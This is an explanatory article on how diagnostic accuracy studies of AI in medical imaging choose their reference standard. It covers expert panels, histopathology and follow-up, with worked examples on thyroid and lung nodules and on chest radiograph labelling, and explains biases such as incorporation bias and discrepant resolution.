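# Expert Consensus, Histopathology and Follow-up as Ground Truth for AI in Medical Imaging

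## How a diagnostic accuracy study works

Medical imaging uses ultrasound, X-ray, computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance to produce pictures of the inside of the body that someone must then interpret. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now do part of this work. A developer trains a program on many labelled images, and the program then gives each new image a score or a category, such as a 70% probability that a lump is cancer. To find out how often a program or a doctor is right, researchers run a diagnostic accuracy study. They select patients, obtain a reading of each patient's images, and compare every reading with a separate answer that they treat as correct.

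That separate answer usually comes from a group of experts, a pathologist's examination of tissue under a microscope, or months or years of following the patient. These methods can give different answers for the same patient, so a program's measured accuracy depends partly on which one the researchers chose.

### Two nodules, from scan to diagnosis

A thyroid nodule is a lump in the thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck, that looks different from the surrounding gland on ultrasound. Up to 60% of adults have at least one, according to *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* (Durante, Hegedüs and colleagues, 2023). In unselected groups, only about 1 to 5% of nodules are cancer.

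Suppose an ultrasound scan shows an 18 mm nodule, and the radiologist places it in class 4 of EU-TIRADS, a European scale that rates how suspicious a nodule looks on ultrasound, with 5 as the highest class. Without further tests, researchers could ask several radiologists to review the stored images and, if they agree that the nodule is probably malignant, record that opinion as the right answer.

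In the clinic, the patient goes on to a needle test, because Durante and colleagues advise sampling class 4 nodules larger than 15 mm. A doctor draws loose cells from the nodule through a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them, which is called cytology, and reports one of the six Bethesda categories: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance, follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy, and malignant. A benign result would normally send this patient home with a repeat scan in three to five years, and a malignant one would lead to a recommendation of surgery. A study could use either result as its right answer. If the cells instead show atypia of undetermined significance, and a second sample shows the same, the doctors may offer an operation.

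In histopathology, a surgeon removes the part of the gland that contains the nodule, and a pathologist examines slices of it. Unlike in cytology, the tissue is still in one piece, which matters most for follicular tumours. A follicular carcinoma and a harmless follicular adenoma can have similar cells, but only the carcinoma has broken through its capsule or into blood vessels. Li and Wang (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that an aspirate of loose cells cannot show whether this has happened. A core biopsy, which uses a thicker needle to cut out a thin cylinder of tissue, preserves some of the tissue's structure but samples only part of the nodule.

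The patient might also decline the operation. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), recommends at least five years of yearly ultrasound for nodules with indeterminate or suspicious cytology that are not removed. If the nodule doesn't change in that time, a researcher may well record it as benign, although nobody has examined the tissue.

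Doctors investigate a lung nodule in a similar way, with different tests. A lung nodule is a spot on a chest scan no more than 3 cm across; doctors call anything larger a mass. Suppose a CT scan of a smoker shows a solid nodule of 12 mm. Chest radiologists could give an opinion from the scan alone. For a nodule of 8 mm or more in a high-risk patient, the clinical review *Pulmonary Nodules* (2023) lists three further options, which are a positron emission tomography scan to show how fast the tissue takes up sugar, a biopsy without surgery, and removal. If the patient also had a CT scan two years ago and the nodule's diameter has not changed, guidance from the American College of Radiology (ACR) treats it as usually benign and in no need of tissue sampling.

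A study's records could therefore contain an expert opinion, a needle result, a surgical specimen or a series of unchanged scans for each nodule. The patient's doctors largely decide which of these a nodule has, on clinical grounds and long before any researcher sees the records, and patients who have surgery differ from those who do not.

### The three parts of a study

The vocabulary for such studies comes largely from STARD, a checklist of what to report about them. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) sets out its current general version, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni et al., 2025) adds a version for AI.

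The **index test** is the test under evaluation. In imaging research it may be an AI program, a human reader, or a human reader using an AI program. The **target condition** is what the index test should detect, and it must be worded exactly, for example "this nodule is malignant at the time of the scan". The **reference standard** is the method used to establish whether each patient has the target condition. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for doing this, and they reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that is error-free.

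### Counting right and wrong answers

In a hypothetical study of 100 thyroid nodules, the reference standard is histopathology, which finds 20 malignant and 80 benign nodules. The index test is an AI program that marks each nodule positive (probably malignant) or negative. A two-by-two table shows how many nodules have each combination of AI and histopathology results.

| | Malignant by reference standard | Benign by reference standard | Total |
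|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| AI negative | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 18 cancers that the program marked positive are true positives, and the 64 benign nodules it marked negative are true negatives. The 16 benign nodules it marked positive are false positives, and the two cancers it marked negative are false negatives.

*Sensitivity* is the share of malignant nodules that the test marks positive, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of benign nodules that it marks negative, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Both are calculated from nodules grouped by the reference standard, but a patient with a test result needs to know how likely that result is to be correct. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct, here 18 of 34, or 53%, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct,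 here 64 of 66, or 97%.

The calculation of all four figures treats the reference standard as free of error, so every disagreement counts against the index test, as Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) note in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of diagnostic tests. If the pathologist missed a cancer that the program caught, that cancer is counted as one of the 16 false positives.

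Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the target condition, which was 20% in the invented study. If the same program, still with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, were run on 1,000 nodules from an ordinary clinic where 5% are malignant, it would mark 45 of the 50 cancers positive, but also 190 of the 950 benign nodules. Its positive predictive value would fall to 45 of 235, or 19%. Among patients already scheduled for surgery, where prevalence might be 60%, the positive predictive value would be 87%.

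Bell, Macaskill and Loy (2020), in *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation*, give a more extreme example, a scan for bulging arteries in the brain. The scan's positive predictive value is 91% when 74% of patients have the condition and 6.9% when 2% do. They hold sensitivity and specificity constant in the calculation, but warn that in practice both tend to shift too, because patients in low-prevalence settings often have milder or earlier disease.

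### Cut-offs and the area under the curve

Most AI programs produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Suppose a program scores three malignant nodules at 90, 70 and 40, and four benign ones at 60, 30, 20 and 10. With a cut-off of 65, it catches two of the three cancers and clears all four benign nodules. With a cut-off of 35, the same program catches all three cancers but raises one false alarm.

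A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each point represents one possible cut-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal. The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the curve into one number, which is 1 for a test that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. The seven nodules above form twelve pairs of one malignant and one benign nodule. The malignant nodule scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

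The AUC averages over all cut-offs, so a high AUC does not mean that the cut-off in use suits the clinic. Radiologists also have a cut-off for calling an image abnormal, though Bell and colleagues observe that it may be implicit or even unconscious. Two equally skilled radiologists can therefore have quite different sensitivities if one calls more scans abnormal than the other.

### Testing the program, and testing the doctor who uses it

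In a standalone test, the program reads a set of stored images with no human involved, and the researchers score its output against the reference standard. To compare the program with people, they need a **reader study**, in which several clinicians read the same cases. In many reader studies, the clinicians also read each case with the program's output in view, either straight after the unaided reading or some weeks later, to give them time to forget the images. The index test for these aided readings is the clinician and the program together.

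A program's standalone accuracy does not determine how well a radiologist will do when using it. Suppose a radiologist misses four of 20 cancers and a program misses two. If the program's two misses are among the radiologist's four, a radiologist who accepted every positive mark would still miss two. If the program misses different cancers, the same radiologist would miss none, but would also accept the program's false alarms. Real readers also reject correct marks and sometimes abandon their own correct opinion because the program disagrees. Li and Wang therefore recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that the study captures changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

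In live ultrasound scanning, the person holding the probe chooses the views the program receives, whereas a reader study usually gives everyone the same finished images. A good result on those images may not carry over to an operator who captures poorer ones.

### Three target conditions that papers often merge

Papers on nodules often use "malignant", "cancer" and "suspicious" almost interchangeably, and these words can stand for three different target conditions.

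*Malignant now* means that the nodule contains cancer at the time of the scan. Tissue is the natural evidence for it.

Screening studies, in which most participants never have a biopsy, commonly label patients by whether they were diagnosed with cancer within a set number of years. A patient with a slow tumour that nobody samples then counts as negative, and a patient whose tumour first appears a year after a clean scan counts as positive, even though there was no tumour to see on the scan. Bossuyt and colleagues class studies that sort patients by a future event as prognostic, whereas STARD mainly covers diagnostic accuracy.

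*Suspicious enough to biopsy* describes a decision, and pathology cannot directly show whether that decision was right, because a biopsy that finds benign tissue may still have been justified. Researchers can instead have an expert panel judge the decision or check it against a written rule, but the rules differ. Durante and colleagues set the threshold for sampling a class 5 thyroid nodule at more than 10 mm. The British guidelines of 2014, as Moorthy and colleagues describe them, call for sampling every nodule that looks indeterminate or more suspicious, whatever its size.

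An 8 mm class 5 nodule that contains a small, slow-growing cancer is malignant now, but if it stays the same size and nobody samples it, it will not count as a cancer diagnosis within two years. It is below the European size threshold for biopsy, but the 2014 British guidelines recommend sampling it. A program that marks this nodule positive is therefore right by two of these four standards and wrong by the other two. Whether the cancer would ever have harmed the patient is a separate question. Li and Wang point out that a program trained to recognise cancer in tissue may also pick up cancers that would never become clinically important.

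### Why "reference standard" and not "ground truth"

AI papers usually call the right answers "ground truth". *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) treats this term as interchangeable with "reference standard", but methodologists have good reason to prefer the second, because "ground truth" suggests that the answers are simply facts. The term "reference standard" refers to a method, so a reader can ask how often that method is wrong and which form of the disease it detects. Reitsma and colleagues write that a perfect reference standard is rarely available.

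Mermel argues that researchers who compare a program with something that falls short of an accepted reference standard should report agreement instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. By that rule, a program that matches one radiologist's readings 90% of the time has 90% agreement with that radiologist, but its accuracy is unknown.

Specialists on an expert panel combine their judgements about what the images, and any other information they receive, most likely show. In histopathology, a pathologist diagnoses tissue removed by needle or surgery. In follow-up, doctors monitor the lesion and record whether it grows, disappears or leads to a cancer diagnosis.

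## Expert panels as the reference standard

Researchers can convene an expert panel for any set of stored images, including those of patients who never had a biopsy or a second scan. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel of three experts as a common reference standard for testing AI when no firmer evidence exists. But panels differ in how they combine opinions and what information they have, and these differences can lead the same experts to different answers for the same patient.

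### Four panel procedures

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found 318 studies from June 2012 to October 2022 that used a panel as the reference standard. In 97 of these, the index test was a software tool such as an AI program. They sorted the panels into four types, which are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose three radiologists, A, B and C, judge the 18 mm thyroid nodule from the earlier example using only its ultrasound images. A and B think it is malignant, and C thinks it is benign.

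In an *independent panel*, each expert judges the case alone, and the researchers combine the answers using a rule they set in advance. Under a majority vote, a nodule that most but not all of the experts call malignant counts as malignant. Some researchers instead require unanimity and exclude every case without it, including this nodule. Of the 318 studies, 104 (33%) used independent panels.

In a *consensus panel*, the experts discuss every case together from the start and try to agree. One expert might persuade the others by pointing out a feature they had overlooked, or might give way to a more senior colleague. If they still disagree, they can vote or call in someone else. Kellerhuis and colleagues counted 86 studies that used consensus panels (27%). *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) used one to test a general-purpose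 AI model on 110 photographs of the mouth. Five clinicians discussed each photograph until they agreed unanimously. The researchers kept no record of individual opinions, so nobody can now tell whether the five agreed on a photograph at once or after a long argument.

In a *staged panel*, the experts first judge the cases separately, then meet to discuss only those on which they differ. This nodule would go to the meeting, but one that all three had called benign would not. There were 36 staged panels (11%). *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes a dental example. Three oral radiologists separately read 256 X-ray images of tooth roots, discussed the disputed ones, and settled any remaining disagreements by a two-to-one vote. Hassanein and colleagues considered reliability testing inapplicable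 to a consensus standard, so they did not report how often the three had agreed before they met, although they could have calculated this from the separate readings.

In a *tiebreaker panel*, two experts judge the case first and a third decides if they differ. If A and C read the nodule first, they disagree, and B decides that it is malignant. The result is the same as a majority vote of all three, provided B would have judged the nodule the same way without knowing it was in dispute. B doesn't have to read the cases on which the others agree. Only 26 studies (8%) used this method. The third expert's verdict can look more authoritative than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that researchers should treat it as one more opinion, because a different third expert might have decided the other way.

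Kellerhuis and colleagues could not work out which procedure the panel had followed in the remaining 66 studies (21%). Forty studies (13%) did not report the number of experts per panel. Among those that did, the median was three and the range was 1 to 20. Many of the independent panels had only two members, who cannot form a majority when they disagree, and no stated way of settling disagreements.

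Some studies used a panel for only some patients and another reference standard, such as an autopsy, for the rest. Methodologists call this differential verification. Kellerhuis and colleagues list 46 such studies (14%) in their table but write "at least 8%" in their text.

Only 16 studies (5%) asked panel members how sure they were about each patient, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10. Without that information, a nodule that the panel thinks is barely more likely malignant than benign gets the same label as one that every member is sure is malignant. Some researchers who did ask used the answers to exclude patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against excluding patients on whom the panel disagrees, because this makes the index test look better than it would if all patients were included.

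### What happens when two panels read the same images

Duggan and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested how much the method of settling disagreements matters. They took 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India and assigned six American board-certified radiologists to each, in two panels of three. Each radiologist first checked the image alone for six findings. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously on a website, where members took turns labeling the image and leaving comments. Discussion stopped when all three agreed or after two rounds, although one panel continued for up to three more rounds on unresolved cases. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

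Duggan and colleagues had no certain answer to compare the two panels against, so they measured how well the panels agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no reliability, and which gives weight to agreement on rare findings. Even where alpha was about 0.3, the panels gave the same answer for more than 70% of images, because most images were negative for any one finding.

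| Finding | Two single readers | Majority vote of each panel | Positive if any panel member says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
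| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Three readers voting by majority were more consistent than one reader for every finding. The best procedure otherwise depended on why the radiologists disagreed. For fractures, some readers had usually overlooked a subtle break and accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. A majority vote therefore discards many real fractures that only one reader noticed. For edema, the radiologists saw much the same image but used different thresholds for calling it abnormal. Discussion brought the panels closer together, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that a clear written threshold would also help. For airspace opacity, the radiologists usually disagreed about what to call a shadow that they could all see, and voting worked as well as discussion.

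The rule that one "yes" is enough increases false positives, which the fracture result may not show. Suppose each of three readers detects 70% of fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 10% of normal images, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote would detect 78% of fractures and wrongly mark about 3% of normal images. Counting any single "yes" would detect 97% but wrongly mark 27% of normal images. The rule suits findings that are hard to spot but easy to confirm once someone points them out.

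The choice of procedure also changes how many patients are recorded as having the condition. In one of the two panels, discussion raised the number of positive images by 8% to 66% for every finding except edema, for which it fell by 6%. A program that marked a faint fracture on one of these images could be scored as wrong against the majority vote and right against the label reached by discussion. In one case, radiologists disagreed about whether there was a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, and after discussion one panel recorded it as present and the other as absent.

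Agreement between panels was lowest for nodules. Alpha was 0.37 when each panel voted and fell to 0.33 after discussion, partly because one panel was more inclined to answer "possibly", which Duggan and colleagues counted as present. They conclude that researchers may need data from another kind of scan for such findings. Their radiologists had no subspecialty fellowship training, and more specialised readers might have agreed more often. The study also measures only consistency, and two panels that agreed on every image could still both miss the same nodules.

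### How often five radiologists agree

CheXpert, a widely used public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford, has a test set of 500 images. Five radiologists labelled each image independently, and the majority label is treated as correct. Elangovan and colleagues grouped the images by how many of the five radiologists agreed. The following counts for six of the findings come from their figures.

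| Finding | Positive by majority | By 3 votes to 2 | By 4 votes to 1 | By all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 264 | 55 | 67 | 142 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 104 | 35 | 37 | 32 |
| Edema | 78 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | 153 | 65 | 56 | 32 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 72 | 73 | 6 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 29 | 22 | 6 | 1 |

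All five radiologists saw an enlarged heart in only 6 of the 151 images labeled positive in the reference standard. Another 72, nearly half, would have been labeled negative if one fewer radiologist had seen an enlarged heart. Heart size varies continuously, so some of this disagreement is probably about where "enlarged" begins. In one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, a panel member in the minority convinced the other two by measuring the width of the heart against that of the chest.

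Elangovan and colleagues use a simple model to show how split votes affect test scores. If 60% of radiologists would choose the majority answer for an image, another radiologist with similar training has a 60% chance of matching it. On a large set of such images, that radiologist will score about 60%, however skilled they are, and somebody tossing a coin will score about 50%. The results of three further radiologists who read the CheXpert images fitted this pattern. For cardiomegaly, they matched the majority on 66% of images with a three-to-two vote and 98% of images with a unanimous vote.

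Disputed images can make a weak reader look nearly as good as a strong one. In detecting medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists were right on 98% of the 345 images with a unanimous vote, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.0 on 72%. On the 50 images with a three-to-two vote, the radiologists scored 67% and the model 62%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Dropping the disputed images would be a poor solution, since for cardiomegaly it would leave 162 of the 500 images, only six of them positive.

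### What the panel can see

Extra experts help with mistakes that vary from one person to the next, such as a fracture that one reader overlooks, but they cannot add information that the image doesn't contain. Suppose 100 patients each have a lung nodule, and in 20 of them it lies behind the heart or a rib and leaves no visible trace on the radiograph. If each radiologist finds 80% of the other nodules, and their misses are unrelated, one radiologist will find 64 of the 100. A majority vote of three will find about 72, and a vote of five about 75. No panel of any size will find more than 80. On CT, which shows the chest in thin slices, a single radiologist who detects 90% of nodules will find 90.

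The information available to the experts generally matters more than the number of experts. This view rests mostly on reasoning, and Kellerhuis and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how the number of experts affects the accuracy of a panel's final answer.

In many AI studies, the panel sees the same image as the AI program. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists had only the chest radiograph, and the five CheXpert labels are also readings of the radiograph. Hassanein and colleagues used the same flat dental image for their three experts and the AI model, although they note that cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional dental scan, can detect more lesions. With this design, a lesion that neither the experts nor the program can detect in the image counts as a true negative. If the program detects a real lesion from a faint trace that the experts cannot see, the study counts it as a false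 positive.

The panel can instead have *a better image*, such as a CT scan taken soon after the radiograph, which lets it catch nodules that both the program and the radiologists missed. However, the study must then be limited to patients who had both scans, and doctors do not order CT scans at random. Even then, the CT scan may show that a nodule exists without showing whether it is cancer.

A third option is the full patient record, which may include symptoms, laboratory results, other scans and later events. If a shadow on a radiograph vanished after a course of antibiotics, the panel has good reason to call it an infection. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, an accuracy study of tests for a disorder of the tube between the middle ear and the throat, six specialists in two panels worked from a summary of each patient's history, examination, hearing test and response to earlier treatment.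 Both panels judged 20 of the patients so that the researchers could check whether the panels agreed. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on programs that suggest diagnoses to the public, describes a "delayed-type reference standard", in which clinicians review the record after a set period. This requires someone to contact the patients, for example by telephone, to learn how their symptoms developed.

Knowing what happened later can also mislead a panel. A radiologist who knows that a patient was diagnosed with lung cancer a year after the scan may find a suspicious spot on it that nobody would otherwise have reported. Patients who seemed well also tend to have fewer tests, so the panel knows least about the cases that everyone assumed were normal.

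The information a panel should have depends on the target condition. If the target is whether a radiologist should have reported a nodule from a particular radiograph, a CT-based standard would count it as an error to miss a nodule that is invisible on that radiograph. If the target is whether the patient has a nodule, a standard based on the radiograph alone would not count the misses that matter most to the patient. When a paper describes its standard only as "the consensus of three experts", readers can't tell what information the panel used. Kellerhuis and colleagues ask researchers to report it, along with the panel's size, expertise and way of reaching decisions.

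### When the index test helps to decide the right answer

A panel with access to the full record may also see the result of the test being evaluated (the index test). If that result influences the panel's verdict, the test is partly compared with itself, which is known as incorporation bias. In 58 of the 318 studies (18%), the researchers gave the panel the index test's result, and in another 18 (6%) it was unclear whether they had.

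If the index test is a new, sharper CT scan, hiding its result from the panel withholds useful evidence and may make the final diagnosis less accurate. Kellerhuis and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether showing or hiding the result will cause the bigger problem in a given study, and recommend hiding it as the cautious choice. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* hid the results of the tests it was studying from the panels, except for tympanometry, a pressure test of the eardrum that ear specialists already use routinely.

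In a study of animal radiographs, the AI program's output was itself counted in the consensus. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, ran commercial software on the radiographs of 50 cats and dogs. Eleven veterinary radiologists each reported on about half of the animals, giving an average of between five and six reports per animal. The researchers counted the software as an observer alongside the radiologists, and recorded each possible finding as abnormal if at least half of the observers had marked it abnormal.

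Suppose five radiologists read an animal's images, and two of them call a finding abnormal. By their votes alone, the finding would be classed as normal. Now suppose the software's vote is counted too. If it marks the finding abnormal, three of the six observers have done so, which is enough to class the finding as abnormal. If it marks the finding normal, the finding stays normal. The software is counted as correct either way.

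The software reached an accuracy of 90.2%, higher than ten of the eleven radiologists. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a commentary with the same title, call the method circular and object that nobody checked the answers against surgery, pathology or later outcomes. They also point out that 84% of the findings were normal, so calling every finding normal would have given 84% accuracy. The software missed 31% of the abnormal findings.

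Ndiaye and colleagues defend the consensus as drawing on the wisdom of a crowd rather than one expert. They concede that it may sometimes be wrong, but argue that the comparison between the software and the radiologists remains fair. This argument has some merit, because each radiologist was also judged against a consensus that included their own vote. The absolute figures are harder to defend, and the published results don't show how much the software's own vote contributed to its 90.2%. The researchers could have avoided the problem by judging each observer only against the others.

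Researchers can also let the index test influence the reference standard by rechecking only the cases where it disagrees with the panel. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against this practice, which statisticians call discrepant resolution. Suppose a program and a panel agree on 80 of 100 nodules, and an extra expert reviews the other 20 and sides with the program on 12. If the researchers correct the panel's answers to match the expert's, agreement rises from 80% to 92%. Agreement could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the other 80 nodules, where the program and the panel might both have been wrong.

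### Agreement or accuracy

A panel's labels are opinions even if its members never see the program's output, so matching them shows only that the program agrees with those experts. Under Mermel's rule, researchers should then report agreement rather than accuracy. FDA guidance gives the same advice for any comparison with a method that does not qualify as a reference standard, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong."

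In the invented study of 100 thyroid nodules, the program had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If the labels had come from a panel that did not qualify as a reference standard, the FDA would call the same figures the *positive percent agreement* and the *negative percent agreement*. Researchers could not report predictive values, because nobody would know which patients had cancer. They would also have to state the direction of the comparison, because the program marked 18 of the panel's 20 positive nodules (90%), but the panel called only 18 of the program's 34 positive nodules malignant (53%).

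The FDA discourages giving a single figure for overall agreement. In the CheXpert test set, a majority of the radiologists saw pneumonia in 11 of the 500 images. A program that marked every image negative would agree with the majority on 98% of the images but find none of the 11.

Low agreement between a program and an expert panel is also hard to interpret, because the program may be poor or it may be more accurate than the panel. According to the FDA, no statistical method can distinguish these cases using only the program's agreement with the panel. Researchers need outside evidence, such as pathology, or a model with further assumptions, such as latent class analysis, which estimates each rater's errors from the pattern of agreement.

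Defenders of expert panels reply that this sets too high a standard. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, observe that most conditions have no single, error-free test. By the usual definition, a reference standard need only be the best available method, and for some conditions that is expert judgement. Doctors diagnose lupus, for example, by applying criteria that specialists have agreed on, and the FDA lists such criteria among its examples of reference standards. Mermel also accepts a substitute that is closely related to patient outcomes where no gold standard exists.

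The FDA allows researchers to report sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard constructed by a panel. The panel must define its criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before the study collects samples, and the test's label must describe them. Radiologists who vote on images without written criteria fall far short of these requirements. The FDA leaves the choice of the best available method to "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators, so two research groups could reasonably describe the same result in different terms.

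The disagreement narrows once a study states its target condition. "Airspace opacity on this radiograph" describes how an image looks to trained readers, and no biopsy could define it better than a careful panel does. The same is largely true of "suspicious enough to biopsy". For these conditions, a study can reasonably report sensitivity against an expert standard, as long as it also reports how often the experts disagreed. "This nodule is malignant at the time of the scan" is instead a claim about tissue, which a pathologist can examine directly for many nodules.

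## Histopathology as the reference standard

A pathologist examines tissue directly, while a radiologist infers from an image what the tissue is probably like. Li and Wang note that a surgical specimen shows the arrangement of the cells, the appearance of each cell and the border where a tumour meets normal tissue. Laboratories can also test the specimen for proteins and gene activity. Doctors define most cancers by features like these. For example, a pathologist can see tumour cells growing through the capsule of a thyroid nodule, which a radiologist can only infer from signs such as an irregular edge on ultrasound.

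Pathologists also tend to misjudge different nodules than radiologists do. Some thyroid cancers have smooth edges and look harmless on ultrasound, so a panel of radiologists may make the same mistake as a program on such a nodule. The smooth outline has little effect on a pathologist, who examines the cells under a microscope. The pathologist may misjudge other nodules, but the program has no particular tendency to misjudge the same ones.

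Histopathology is not fully independent of the scan. Doctors use the scan to aim the biopsy needle, and they often note on the pathologist's request form how suspicious the lesion looked. Errors can also occur at several points between the scan and the pathologist's report.

### From the nodule to the slide

A biopsy needle can pass beside a small cancer or enter a harmless part of the same lump. The pathologist may then correctly report benign tissue, and the researchers will record a benign nodule. Breast clinics look for this error by checking whether the tissue could explain the imaging findings. Of 766 breast biopsies in *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* (2026), 59 (7.7%) at first appeared not to fit the imaging. Forty-six of these were lesions of uncertain malignant potential, which left 13 (1.7%) with a real conflict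 between scan and tissue. The check cannot detect a cancer that the needle missed if the cancer also looks benign on the scan. It also gives the image some influence over the final diagnosis.

A needle biopsy can also take too little tissue. *Concordance of immunohistochemistry for predictive and prognostic factors in breast cancer* compared the biopsy with the surgical specimen in 923 patients at an Italian hospital. The results matched for oestrogen receptor status in 98% of patients, but for HER2, a protein that helps determine drug treatment, they matched in only 68%. Pathologists find HER2 hard to score, so sampling probably accounts for only part of the gap. These tests also describe a cancer that doctors already know about, not whether the patient has one. An operation provides more tissue, but the pathologist still examines a limited number of thin slices and may miss the spot where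 a follicular carcinoma breaks through its capsule.

Researchers can attach a correct pathology result to the wrong nodule. Suppose a patient has an 18 mm nodule and a 7 mm nodule in the same half of the thyroid. The surgeon removes that half, and the pathologist finds that the small nodule is a papillary carcinoma and the large one is benign. The hospital database lists only "papillary carcinoma". If the researchers give that label to the 18 mm nodule because it is the one in the stored images, a program that correctly called it benign is marked as having produced a false negative. Li and Wang warn that a patient identifier alone is not enough to pair a scan with an aspirate when someone has several nodules. Researchers also need to match the side, position and size.

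According to Li and Wang, cytology is indeterminate for about 15 to 30% of thyroid samples. Researchers who exclude these nodules keep mainly the ones whose cells were easy to classify, and those who wait for surgery learn only about the patients who had it. Some label the nodules with a molecular test instead, which can make the study circular. Li and Wang describe a program that combined ultrasound images with a molecular test result in 333 patients with indeterminate nodules. It reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.73 for the cytology category and the molecular test without the images. But some patients never had surgery, and the researchers labelled their nodules benign partly based on the same molecular test that the program received as an input.

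### When pathologists read the same slide

Even with good tissue from the right place, two pathologists can disagree. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, measured how often practising pathologists match a panel of experts. They drew 240 breast biopsies at random from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately including many borderline cases, and used one slide for each. The panel worked in stages, like those that radiologists form. Three internationally known breast pathologists first read every slide separately, without seeing any earlier diagnosis, and agreed unanimously on 180 of them (75%). They settled the others by discussion over four full-day meetings, using a modified Delphi process, a structured way of bringing a group to agreement.

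Then 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the slides. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the panel's. The table shows the results for four diagnoses. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancer cells confined to the milk ducts.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Biopsies | Agreement of the 115 pathologists | Agreement of the panel members' own first readings |
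|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 23 | 96% | 97% |

The last column overstates the experts' accuracy, because each of them helped to make the consensus. Even so, one in five of their first readings of atypia differed from the diagnosis they later agreed on.

An imaging study usually reduces such diagnoses to two categories, and the rate of disagreement depends on which diagnoses the researchers treat as positive. In the data that Elmore and colleagues published, the 115 pathologists disagreed with the panel in 109 of the 6,900 readings (1.6%) if only invasive carcinoma is positive. If DCIS is positive as well, the number rises to 710 (10.3%), mostly because pathologists find atypia and DCIS hard to tell apart.

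Many pathologists resented the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong, according to *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable in the trade publication CLP. They had some grounds, because difficult cases were far more common in the test set than in a normal week's work, and the participants could not ask for more slides, special stains or a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues also concede that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. In 17 cases, the panel had initially been split and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one, but substituting the participants' diagnosis in those cases barely changed the results.

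Errors in reading tissue may be slightly related to the scan, because some patients may have both difficult slides and difficult images. Pathologists matched the panel on 73% of readings from women with dense breasts and 77% of readings from other women, and dense tissue also makes mammograms harder to read.

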